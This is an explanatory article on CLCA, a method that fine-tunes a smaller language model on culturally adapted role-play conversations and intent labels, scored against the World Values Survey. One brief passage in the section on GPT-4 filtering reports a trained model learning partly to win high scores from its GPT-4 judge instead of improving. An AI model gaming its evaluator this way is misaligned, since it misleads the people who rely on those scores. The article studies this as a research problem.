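# Fine-tuning language models on simulated role-play conversations to teach implicit cultural norms

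## Cultural norms, value surveys and fine-tuning

Large language models absorb attitudes as well as grammar and facts from their training text. Their answers to questions about divorce, religion or obedience to parents are usually closer to opinions in some countries than in others. Several research groups have tried to shift those answers by training a model further on material from one culture. In one approach, two models role-play everyday conversations set in a country such as China or Mexico, and a smaller model trains on the transcripts. Researchers hope the smaller model will learn the unstated rules of conduct that people there follow, and that its answers to questions about values will shift accordingly. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) named this method CLCA and carried out its main test in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*.

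In one generated scene, Zhang Qi, a 45-year-old tourist, is looking for a restroom in a busy shopping mall. Li Wei, a 35-year-old security guard, tells him it is just down the hallway and easy to find. Zhang thanks him and turns to go, and Li then offers to escort him, which is of little practical use. Neither man mentions age, respect or China. The explanation appears only in a note that a model later attached to Li's line, which describes the offer as the courtesy that Chinese custom expects towards an older person.

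One standard survey question is whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad, or something the respondent does not mind. Someone who picks "good" has made an explicit value statement, which is a sentence or survey answer that says what a person or group values. The guard has followed a cultural norm, which is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a given situation. The norm is implicit because he acts on it but never puts it into words. Implicit norms and explicit value statements are only loosely related. A man could walk every older stranger to the restroom and still tell an interviewer that his country has too much respect for authority. CLCA depends on the connection being strong enough for training on conduct to shift a model's answers about values.

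### What "culture" means in these studies

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) reviews 127 publications on culture in language technology. It defines culture broadly, as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that emerge from people's interactions in a society, but most of the work it reviews separates cultures by country or standard language. CLCA also separates them by country, using the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. This choice is partly practical, since the researchers needed countries with enough survey respondents to score a model against.

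Culture also varies within countries. The same literature review gives the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that there is no single type of Egyptian. They also note that they questioned their models in Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians do not speak day to day. In their tests, the models matched upper-class and better-educated respondents more closely than poorer and less-educated ones, and men more closely than women. A model can therefore move towards a country's average while still misrepresenting many of its people. This loss of real variation, whether between cultures or between people within one, is usually called flattening.

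### The World Values Survey

Researchers need a record of what people in a country think to tell whether a model has moved towards that country's values. Nearly all of them use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated academic survey of values and attitudes that began in 1981 and has completed seven waves. Tao, Viberg and colleagues report in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, revised 2024) that it covers 120 countries and territories with over 90% of the world's population. The seventh wave, which started in 2017, has 259 questions on topics such as family, religion, trust, politics and work. Interviewers question representative samples in local languages and record each respondent's age, sex, education and other details.

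The format of value surveys suits language models because most questions offer a fixed list of answers. A country's result on each question is a distribution in which, for example, 62% chose the first option, 25% the second and 13% the third. A researcher can give a model the same question and options and measure how far its answers are from that distribution.

Ten of the questions also determine each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a widely used summary with two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular ones. Researchers often report a model's distance from a country on this map.

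Liu and colleagues treat the WVS as a proxy because what people tell an interviewer can differ from the values they hold. This problem is worse for implicit norms, because a questionnaire records what people are willing to state, and implicit norms are by definition seldom stated. The WVS can measure changes in a model's stated values, but it can't directly measure whether the model has learned to behave like the guard in the mall.

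### The default tilt towards Western values

Language models' default values are closer to those of some countries than others, which is the reason for fine-tuning them on cultural norms. Researchers usually describe these defaults as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Tao and colleagues asked five successive GPT models the ten questions used to place countries on the cultural map, telling each model to answer as an average human being. All five landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

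Newer models show the same tilt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, four of them Chinese, all fell in the self-expressive half. That half is broad, and "Western" describes some of the models in it only loosely, since two small Qwen models from China were so secular that they fell outside the plotted area. The exact positions are also unreliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 42% of model-question pairs, the noise from rewording and random sampling was larger than the spread between models. All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show whether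 the Chinese models would have answered differently in Chinese.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also reports a Western default, but places it in the Catholic European part of the map, whereas Tao and colleagues found a Protestant and English-speaking one. The general Western lean seems solid, but its exact position on the map is much less reliable.

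The tilt also appears in advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, framed for users in ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and he compared the ratings with WVS answers rescaled to the same range. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. The average rests on the strong assumption that a model's rating of advice and a rescaled survey answer are comparable, so the differences between countries are more informative than the overall figure.

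For Japan, by contrast, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training text, but it could also happen without one. In his data, Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries and Nigeria the least, so a model that gave everyone the same mildly individualist advice would be more individualist than the survey in Nigeria and less so in Japan.

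The cause of this tilt is less clear than its existence. Training data is the obvious candidate. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, most of them from Europe and North America, in which African and South American creators accounted for under 0.2%. If data were the only cause, however, models from elsewhere should reflect their home countries more closely. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey respondents from the three countries, and none of the models fitted its own country best. The worst match of all was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese respondents. Tao and colleagues suggest another possible cause, the human ratings that developers use to adjust a model after its initial training. The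 cause matters for the choice of remedy, because adding cultural material is a natural fix if such material is lacking but a less obvious one if the problem lies elsewhere.

### Prompting, and where it runs out

Before anyone trained models on role-play, researchers tried prompting them to take a different point of view. Tao and colleagues used a culture prompt, which specifies only a country. They told each model that it was an average human being born and living in that country, then asked the ten questions again. For GPT-4o, the average distance from the surveyed position fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71% of countries. The effect was very uneven. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Naming a country seems to push a model away from its default answers even where they were already close to the surveyed position.

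AlKhamissi and colleagues prompted models with personas based on real WVS respondents from Egypt and the United States, giving each respondent's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They paired each Egyptian with an American who had the same traits apart from region, which gave 303 personas per country, and compared the model's answers for each persona with that respondent's own. They left out questions that both members of a pair had answered alike, since those could not show whether a model distinguished the countries. Averaged over four models, the answers exactly matched those of the American respondents 34% of the time and those of the Egyptian respondents 27% of the time.

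In a longer version, which they call anthropological prompting, they ask the model to reason about the persona's background, experience and cultural context before answering. With GPT-3.5 and English prompts, this raised exact agreement with the Egyptian respondents from 24% to 28%.

Newer models respond to such prompts only modestly. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models across 13 combinations of country and language, and scored the gap between model and people from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-5.4 to answer as a person from the country cut the gap from 0.344 to 0.313. Asking it to predict how someone from the country would answer cut it more, to 0.270. The gap could not reach zero because the model gave one answer per question in each condition, while people within a country give different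 answers. Asking for a prediction also worked better than role-play for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but it made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both kinds of prompt can only draw out what the model has already learned, because they leave its weights unchanged. If the training text contained little about how Nigerians settle a family quarrel, describing a Nigerian respondent in the prompt will not supply that knowledge. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Liu and colleagues give it as a reason for training the model instead.

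This argument is right but incomplete, because models seem to know more than they show in role-play. The same model came closer to the survey when asked to predict answers than when asked to play a persona. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how similar pairs of countries are in a model's internal states with how similar their people's WVS answers are, using 43 countries. The two measures agree at least as well as the survey agrees with geographic distance. A weak result from a persona prompt could therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but does not use it in character. Training might help in either case, but a better survey score afterwards would not be enough to tell which problem it had solved.

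### Training a model further

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the behaviour that the trainer wants. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a conversation so far, with a wanted output $y$, such as the next reply. The trainer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th word or word-piece of the wanted output and $y_{<t}$ is everything in it before that point. The loss falls as the model gives the wanted words a higher probability. Examples are all the model gets. If a reply is deferential because the other speaker is older, the model must work that out from the pattern, unless the trainer adds text that spells it out.

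Changing every weight takes a lot of memory and can damage abilities the model already has. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory use by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones, the LoRA adapter. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor), and only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ change during training. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 4, the rank used in CLCA, $B$ and $A$ together hold 32,768. Tao and colleagues objected that fine-tuning is affordable only to a few, citing national projects in Sweden and Japan, but adapters have weakened that objection considerably. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained theirs in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

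Choosing what to train on is the harder problem. Generic text works poorly. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Choenni and colleagues in which further training on news or the Bible shifted a model's values but did not reliably steer them towards a chosen culture. Other groups have trained on survey answers, but these teach explicit value statements directly. In their literature review, Liu and colleagues argue for training on conversations, on the grounds that a model's replies to direct questions about norms do not always match its behaviour in ordinary conversation.

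Recordings of conversations that are sorted by culture and annotated for norms are scarce and expensive to make. Researchers usually use synthetic data instead, which is text that a model writes for this purpose. A larger teacher model writes the text, and a smaller student model trains on it. This is cheap, but the student can learn only from what the teacher produces, so if the teacher writes a caricature of a Mexican family dinner, the student will train on that caricature.

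For CLCA, the researchers adapt social scenarios, short descriptions of a setting and two characters with private goals, to each of the five countries. A large teacher model plays both characters, and a second model removes conversations that are badly written or culturally implausible. A model then gives each turn an intent label, such as the note on the security guard's offer. The label is a short description of what the speaker meant and, where relevant, which cultural expectation shaped it. Using a LoRA adapter, the researchers train the student both to continue the conversations and to produce the labels. This pairing draws on psychological theories of how people learn a culture from those around them. Finally, the student answers WVS questions under persona prompts, and the researchers compare its answers with those of real respondents.

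## Theories of how people learn norms, and what the method takes from them

CLCA takes its name and its two training tasks from research on how children acquire the customs of the people around them. In *Cultural Learning*, Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993) distinguished learning from another person and learning through them. A young chimpanzee may find a stone and an open nut where its mother left them and work out how to crack nuts. Its mother's activity helped, but it has learned nothing about her technique. In cultural learning, which is learning through another person, the learner tries to see the situation as that person sees it and keeps something of their point of view.

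### Imitation, instruction and collaboration

In this theory, cultural learning takes three forms, which appear at different ages. Imitative learning comes first, at around nine months. Suppose an infant watches her mother open a jar. If she gets the lid off in her own way, she has learned only that jars open. If she makes the twisting motion without pressing, because she doesn't understand that it is meant to open the jar, she is mimicking. She learns imitatively when she copies the action and understands what it is for.

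This means that imitation involves reading other people's intentions from the start. Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, reviews the evidence that infants can do this. Eighteen-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something often did it themselves, though they had never seen it done. Children of about that age who saw one deliberate and one accidental action mostly copied the deliberate one. In another experiment, an adult switched on a light with her head. Fourteen-month-olds copied this if her hands had been free, but used their own hands if hers had been full. Some psychologists explain parts of these results by distraction or other simple mechanisms, though Tomasello argues that results from later tasks are harder to explain this way.

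Instructed learning follows at about four. A child takes in an adult's instruction and later uses it to direct herself, for example by telling herself to find the corner piece of a puzzle. Repeating the words is not enough. A two-year-old who reaches for an electrical outlet, stops and shouts "No!" is probably stopping for some other reason, such as an earlier punishment, rather than because he told himself to.

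Collaborative learning, in which peers work out an answer that none of them knew, begins at age six or seven. For example, two children may both believe that pouring water into a narrower glass changes the amount. One points out that the water is higher and the other that it is narrower, and together they often reach the right conclusion.

Tomasello's 2016 review makes one large amendment to the original theory, which treated children mainly as seekers of useful skills. Later experiments showed that children also copy in order to belong. They reproduce steps that plainly do nothing, and they copy more exactly when they can see no goal. They also enforce what they have learned. If a puppet plays a game in a way that breaks the rules used at that table, three-year-olds step in with remarks such as "That's the wrong way!" Children are under pressure from their group to conform, and they tend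 to give in to it and apply it to others.

### How CLCA uses the theory

Liu and colleagues match one training task to each of the first two forms. Training the student model to continue a conversation represents imitative learning. Training it to produce intent labels represents both instructed learning and the reading of intentions. Only labels that mention a cultural expectation count as instruction, so the note about courtesy to an older man qualifies, but a label like "Offering help" does not.

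The method leaves out collaboration on the grounds that it creates new culture, whereas the aim is to adapt models to existing cultures. The 1993 theory partly supports this, since it describes collaboration as creating culture more than transmitting it. But it also allows that children in similar circumstances may work out the same ideas generation after generation, and Tomasello later wrote that many traditions are passed on through joint activity. Collaboration would also be hard to fit into this kind of training, because the two copies of the teacher model that produce the conversation don't learn from it, and the student is trained only on the transcript.

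Liu and colleagues describe imitative learning as copying behaviour without necessarily understanding the intent behind it, which Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner would call mimicking rather than imitation. The student does have some information about intent, however, because its training examples include the speaker's private goal. In the shopping mall, the guard's goal was to help Zhang find the restroom while keeping people moving. His offer of an escort does little for that goal, which is why it is informative. Norms often appear in the parts of an action that its practical purpose does not explain, and children copy those parts faithfully.

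Fine-tuning also copies unnecessary actions, but for a simpler reason: the loss counts every word of the reply. Infants prefer to copy deliberate actions over accidental ones, but fine-tuning doesn't make this distinction. If the teacher ends every conversation with three rounds of thanks, the student will learn that along with the courtesy.

The match with instruction is better in one respect. Adults often teach children in general statements, such as "Chestnuts grow on these kinds of trees", and children treat these as facts rather than one person's opinion. A label describing what is customary in Chinese culture has the same general form. But the theory also requires the learner to use the instruction to govern its own conduct, and nothing in the training guarantees that. A student could become good at writing notes about deference without becoming more deferential in its own replies,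 much like the toddler at the outlet. Both tasks change the same adapter, so learning one may affect the other, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, takes a stricter view and reserves the term "cultural learning" for learning through mechanisms that are specialised, by genes or by culture, for passing culture on. CLCA does not meet that definition, since the same procedure would train the student on arithmetic. This matters more if someone cites the success of human children as a reason to expect the method to work than if the theory is just a source of ideas for training tasks, which is mostly how Liu and colleagues use it. They write of training that "mirrors" the two forms of learning, and say that they do not mean to treat models as people.

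### Explicit and implicit norms

A newer theory comes closer to explaining why anyone would train a model's weights to teach it norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, treat a person as something like a language model with a memory attached. People mostly act, on this account, by answering the question of what someone like them does in a situation like this one. Leaving out how the question is worded, a person's action is a sample from

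$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t^{(1)}, \ldots, z_t^{(K)}),$$

where $o_t$ is what the person observes at time $t$, and each $z_t$ is a thought or memory that the person has brought to mind. The network $p$ stands for everything that long experience has built into the person, and its weights change slowly.

In their example, Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. If she recalls that eating apples is forbidden, she is more likely to take the banana. If she sees an apple and a plate instead, she doesn't need to recall that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already in $p$.

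Explicit norms resemble the ban on apples. People can state them exactly, as they do in laws and proverbs. A newly learned explicit norm is stored in memory and affects conduct only when the person recalls it. Implicit norms resemble the knowledge about plates. They are stored in the weights and affect conduct without the person's attention, and nobody can put them exactly into words. For example, members of a culture agree on when someone is standing too close in conversation, but they could not write down a rule that gives the right answer in every case.

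Leibo and colleagues draw several conclusions from this difference. Having to remember a string of digits should interfere with explicit norms far more than implicit ones, because it disrupts the reasoning that explicit norms need. Argument can persuade someone to abandon an explicit obligation, such as donating to a distant charity, but it has little effect on implicit norms, which change only through repetition. When the two kinds of norm conflict, people usually follow the implicit one. An explicit norm can also become implicit if someone follows it often enough to do so without thinking, a process they compare to fine-tuning.

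On this account, a persona prompt works like a memory Alice has just recalled, while fine-tuning works like long habit. If the norms are implicit, they belong in the weights, and repeated examples are the right way to put them there. This is probably the best theoretical argument for CLCA's general approach, although Liu and colleagues published the method before this theory appeared.

One limit of the argument is that its definition of an implicit norm is stricter than CLCA needs. The guard's norm is implicit in the looser sense that people follow it but seldom mention it. They could easily state it as "be courteous to older people", and an intent label can convey that general rule. But it is hard to state how far to press an offer of help once the other man has said thank you and turned away, and a learner would need many examples to pick that up.

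The argument is also partly circular. Leibo and colleagues use language models to represent the human mind, and some of their evidence comes from how language models behave. For instance, they point out that changing a model's weights alters its behavior more robustly than prompting does. That may well be true, but it is already a finding about models, so drawing on human psychology adds no independent evidence that fine-tuning will work on a model.

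The theory also helps explain why implicit norms are hard to detect with a survey. People who follow such a norm often cannot say what it is, and may invent a reason for following it when asked.

### The gap between what people say and what they do

Social psychologists have been studying the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do since the 1930s. Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of strong prejudice against Asians. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

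Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that textbooks often misread LaPiere by presenting his finding as proof that attitudes do not govern behaviour. On their reading, LaPiere understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap he found was between people's real attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. This is more troubling for CLCA than the textbook reading, because CLCA relies on a questionnaire to show what the student has learned.

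LaPiere's result is extreme, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who met the couple at the door. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, found a moderate average correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behaviour under typical conditions. Squaring that gives about 0.17, so differences in attitude account for roughly a sixth of the differences in behaviour.

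The same analysis found that social pressure weakens the connection. People who all feel obliged to do something will do it whatever they privately think, and cultural norms create this kind of pressure. The guard's offer is good evidence that his society expects courtesy to older men, but rather poor evidence of his own opinion about authority. Conduct that follows a norm may therefore be among the worst evidence of what people value.

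The method could still work, because these correlations compare individuals and CLCA is mainly meant to match countries. Deference could be a poor guide to one guard's opinions even if countries with more deference had, on average, more people who approve of authority. Correlations between country averages are often stronger than correlations between individuals. The psychological studies above do not show whether they are strong enough for the values in the WVS.

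### What has to be true for the method to work

CLCA rests on a series of assumptions, some of which Liu and colleagues state and some of which follow from the design.

1. **The teacher model holds the culture's norms.** The main teacher is Llama 3.1 70B, which Liu and colleagues call a "hypothetical" expert on each culture. They accept that people from the culture are the real experts, and only checks against such people can show how close the teacher comes.

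2. **Role-play brings those norms out.** The teacher might know how people in Mexico decline an invitation and still write generic small talk. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by adding short descriptions of the culture to the teacher's instructions, such as "highly hierarchical" for China and "moderately traditional" for Mexico.

3. **Filtering keeps the faithful conversations.** A GPT-4 model judges whether each conversation fits the culture. If the judge has the same stereotype of Japan as the teacher, it will approve the caricature and may reject a realistic scene that looks unfamiliar.

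4. **Imitating conduct changes the student's values.** Liu and colleagues call this behaviour-driven value change, and contrast it with methods that train on value statements and hope for a change in behaviour.

5. **Survey answers reveal the change.** The method takes the student's choices under persona prompts as a sign of values that it has acquired.

6. **A country is a fair unit of culture.** The training data has one set of conversations per country, with one description of the national culture behind all of them. Regional and class differences can enter only if the teacher happens to write them in.

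The second assumption complicates the fourth. The descriptions in the teacher's instructions come from two established summaries of national values, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the map draws on WVS answers. The method therefore starts from a short statement of a country's values rather than from conduct alone. It turns that statement into conversations, trains the student on them, and then asks the student about values. The student never sees the words "highly hierarchical" from the instructions, and a phrase summarizing ten survey questions contains far less information than the full survey. Still, a better score could partly reflect the description in the instructions, passed on through the conversations.

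The assumptions can also fail without lowering the survey score. If the student model starts out too Western, a teacher model that exaggerates Chinese deference could still move the student's answers in the right direction and improve the score.

### Where the comparison with children breaks down

Children learn a culture from people who belong to it, and from an early age they are selective about whom they copy. Tomasello cites a study in which infants preferred to imitate people who spoke their own language. The student model in CLCA learns Chinese, Japanese and Mexican conduct from a model developed in the United States, through conversations written in English. It might be closer to an adult who learns Japanese manners from a television drama written by foreigners. That person could learn a good deal, but would have no way to tell which parts were accurate.

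A deeper difference is that the CLCA student gets no response to what it does, whereas children try things out and other people smile, frown or correct them. Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behaviour that a community backs with a recognised pattern of approval and disapproval. Without that pattern, the behaviour may be a habit or a convention, but it is not a norm. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026), a later paper that shares two of CLCA's three authors, stresses repeated encounters and social feedback, neither of which the CLCA student has.

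The training loss does correct the student, but without regard to manners. Suppose the teacher's guard offers to escort Zhang, and the student gives some probability to a different reply. The loss penalises that probability equally whether the other reply is rude or just as polite in other words. A mother correcting her child would object to an insult, but not to "many thanks" when she expected "thank you".

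People can also learn norms by watching others receive approval or disapproval. A student model could in principle do the same from a transcript in which one character jumps a queue and another rebukes him. But CLCA builds its scenarios around two people's private goals rather than breaches of norms, so such moments occur only by chance.

The method may still work. Language models learn a great deal from text that no child could learn that way, and the student has already been trained on billions of words. The theories describe one way that people come to connect conduct with values, and a model could connect them in another. For example, text about China contains both deferential conversations and statements that approve of authority. Training on the conversations might make the student more likely to produce such statements, just because the two occur together in its earlier training text.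 Or the conversations might only help the student use in character what it had already learned.

The theory makes testable predictions. If the student learns values from conduct, training on conversations with little social content should change its survey answers much less than role-play does. If instruction adds something to imitation, dialogue with labels should work better than dialogue alone. But the association explanation also makes the first prediction, so confirming that prediction would not decide between the two. A better test would be to remove every name, place and mention of nationality from the conversations, leaving only how people treat one another. Much of the shift should remain if the student is learning from conduct, but most of it should disappear if the conversations work mainly by triggering what the student already associates with China.

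## How the role-play conversations are generated and trained on

The scenes in CLCA follow a format that researchers first designed for testing models. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a text environment in which models or people play two characters with different aims. In one scene, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for \$100. The buyer hopes to pay \$80 and the seller hopes to get \$90, but neither knows the other's target. Each character also has a profile with an age, an occupation, a personality and a secret. Friends can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. The characters take turns to speak, gesture or act until one of them leaves or they reach 20 turns. GPT-4 or human raters then score each character on seven scales, including how natural it seemed, whether it broke any social rules and how far it achieved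 its goal.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a way of training models. The researchers gave GPT-4 short cues from existing collections of norms and everyday situations, and it wrote 462 new scenes. From the cue "Travel without food", for instance, it wrote a scene about two friends on a road trip through a remote area, where one wants to keep going and the other wants to turn back and eat. GPT-4 also played the characters in many of the scenes. The researchers kept the conversations in which the characters came closest to their goals, and fine-tuned a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, on them. They did not check the new scenes by hand, and some are muddled. In one about two friends who have fallen out, the second friend's goal is to understand the second friend's feelings, apparently because GPT-4 mixed up the characters.

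Liu and colleagues adopted the format and started from these scenes, but they ignore whether the characters achieve their goals when selecting conversations. This suits their purpose because following a norm often means giving up some of what one wants. A guest who is still hungry but politely refuses a second helping has failed at her goal, so selecting by goal score would tend to remove her conversation. However, CLCA's selection does not favour scenes in which a norm is at stake, so a fluent, believable exchange about directions to a restroom counts as much as a family quarrel.

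### Adapting the scenes to each country

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite the generic scenes for each of the five countries, changing the names, occupations, setting, goals and secrets until each scene was believable there, and to return the results in English. For example, Anthony became Henrik or Kenji, and a bar in London became a teahouse in Suzhou. The goals and secrets also had to help cause or settle a conflict, though the restroom scene suggests that GPT-4's scenes did not always meet this requirement.

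A rewritten scene can keep its original plot. If a road trip moves from the Alps to Yunnan, it may still be about one friend trying to persuade another to keep driving. The teacher model might have the friends settle this disagreement in a recognisably Chinese way, but the disagreement would still come from the original scene.

Liu and colleagues also generated new scenes from two collections of norms. One was *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), for which crowd workers read 104,000 everyday situations, many from Reddit and an advice column, and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The collection covers only English-speaking North America, and Forbes and colleagues point out that other cultures may judge conduct such as greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek quite differently. Wang and colleagues had used the same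 collection for their cues, so North American norms enter CLCA through both the cues and the new scenes.

The other collection was the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs around the world from the Australian broadcaster SBS. It is the only source of scenes that starts from the target cultures themselves. Unfortunately, Liu and colleagues do not report how many of their 1,056 scenarios came from it. A set drawn mostly from the Atlas would test the idea much better than one made mostly of relocated American situations.

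### Two copies of the teacher model

Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then act out each scene. Both receive the setting and the two characters' names, ages, genders and occupations, but each receives only its own character's goal and secret. In one scene about a research project, Jie Li, a 45-year-old senior researcher, privately wants the project to reflect her university's priorities.

Having one model write the whole conversation would be simpler than using separate models, and the result would probably read better. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on Sotopia scenes with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Human raters found the conversations more natural when a single all-knowing model wrote them. Separate models were long-winded and repeated themselves, and asking them to be brief did not easily fix this.

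But the single writer was biased towards agreement. In bargaining scenes, its characters always reached a deal, whereas separately played characters tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. This is a reason to use separate models to teach norms, since much of a culture's etiquette concerns how to refuse, hint and disagree. However, separate models produce clumsier dialogue, some of which the researchers then have to filter out.

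### What the teacher is told about each culture

The country descriptions in the teacher's instructions draw on Hofstede's cultural dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map. Hofstede's dimensions, named after the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, score countries on six traits, such as how readily people accept unequal power, and the map adds its two axes. Liu and colleagues turned the scores into words:

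| | China | Mexico | Japan | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | highly hierarchical | highly hierarchical | moderately hierarchical | moderately equal | moderately equal |
| Self and group | moderately collective | moderately collective | moderately individualistic | highly individualistic | highly individualistic |
| Drive for success | moderate | moderate | high | moderate | moderate |
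| Uncertainty | moderately risk-taking | high avoidance | high avoidance | moderate avoidance | moderately risk-taking |
| Outlook | highly pragmatic | highly normative | highly pragmatic | moderately pragmatic | moderately pragmatic |
| Enjoyment | highly restrained | highly indulgent | moderately restrained | moderately restrained | moderately indulgent |
| Survival or self-expression | little survival | little self-expression | moderate self-expression | uttermost self-expression | uttermost self-expression |
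| Tradition | moderately secular | moderately traditional | uttermost secular | moderately secular | moderately secular |

Some phrases are awkward enough to mislead a model. China leans slightly towards survival values on the map, but a model could easily read "little survival values" as meaning that such values hardly matter there. The descriptions of Germany and the UK differ only in attitudes to uncertainty and enjoyment, so any further difference between German and British conversations has to come from the adapted scenes or from what Llama already associates with the two countries.

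In one German scene, a 15-year-old student and a 65-year-old architect get the same description. Even the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) refers to "many nuanced differences" beneath its two dimensions.

### How GPT-4 filters the conversations

The researchers generated two conversations for each scenario. GPT-4 judged whether each conversation fitted the culture and whether it was well written, and rated its confidence in each answer. A conversation counted as badly written if it repeated many sentences towards the end, which is common when separate models play the characters, or if its content didn't match the setting. GPT-4 then critiqued its own answers and labelled the conversation good or bad overall, with another confidence rating.

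Liu and colleagues discarded a conversation if GPT-4 was highly confident that the writing was bad or that the overall label should be bad. The initial verdict on cultural fit counted only if GPT-4 upheld it on review.

The instructions include no list of customs, so GPT-4 rates "Chinese" or "Mexican" conduct by whatever it associates with those words. In the original Sotopia study, Zhou and colleagues found GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for human raters, especially on goals, money and relationships. They did not include social rules, the scale closest to cultural fit, among these stronger areas.

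Wang and colleagues found another problem with relying on such a judge. Training a model on conversations that GPT-4 had scored highly taught it partly to do better and partly to produce responses that GPT-4 scores highly. On hard scenes, GPT-4 rated the trained model's goal completion at 5.71 out of 10, close to its own 5.89, while human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25. CLCA avoids the most direct form of this problem because its final test is a survey of people, but GPT-4's scoring can still shape the data.

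### Intent labels and the size of the dataset

A model, which Liu and colleagues don't name, then labels every line of the remaining conversations. Its prompt contains the scene, the characters' backgrounds, the conversation so far and a statement that the model is an expert in the culture. The model must say in a short sentence what the speaker meant, and relate this to social or cultural expectations only if it is very certain. The prompt has no field for the characters' private goals, so the labels seem to be an outside observer's guesses.

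| Country | Scenarios | Conversations kept | Share kept | Labels that cite culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 225 | 107 | 24% | 45% |
| Germany | 208 | 85 | 20% | 32% |
| UK | 193 | 143 | 37% | 30% |
| Mexico | 221 | 105 | 24% | 53% |
| Japan | 209 | 69 | 17% | 33% |

The 1,056 scenarios yielded 509 usable conversations. The teacher, Llama, made two attempts at each scenario, so GPT-4 rejected about three-quarters of the conversations, even though a rejection required high confidence. British conversations passed more than twice as often as Japanese ones. Llama may write British characters better, or GPT-4 may be more likely to rate them as believable. The data can't show which explanation is right, but either way the student, which is trained on English text, gets the most material about British culture.

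The share of labels that cite culture is just as hard to interpret. Mexican scenes may contain more culturally specific behaviour than British ones, or a model trained mainly on English text might treat British manners as ordinary and Mexican manners as something to explain. Japan doesn't fit the second explanation very well, since its share is close to those of Germany and the UK.

Liu and colleagues report that conversations average five to seven turns, depending on the country. A turn probably means one line from each character, because the 25 conversations they later gave human raters contained 320 labels, or nearly 13 each. If so, the dataset has roughly 6,600 lines, and about 2,500 of the labels mention culture. Japan accounts for only about 740 lines and 250 such labels.

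### The two training tasks

The student first learns to take part in the conversations. Each of the 509 conversations appears twice in the training data, once from each character's side, which gives 1,018 versions. In one version of the shopping-mall scene, the student learns the guard's lines, and in the other it learns the tourist's. This matters for norms that depend on rank or age, because the student learns both how to treat a senior person and how a senior person replies.

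The second task is to write the intent labels. Here the student receives the setting and the conversation, without an instruction to play anyone. In outline, if $c$ is the shared setting, $g$ the private goal of the character the student is playing, $u_t$ the line spoken at step $t$ and $\ell_t$ its label, the two tasks train the probabilities

$$p(u_t \mid c, g, u_{<t}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\ell_t \mid c, u_{\le t}).$$

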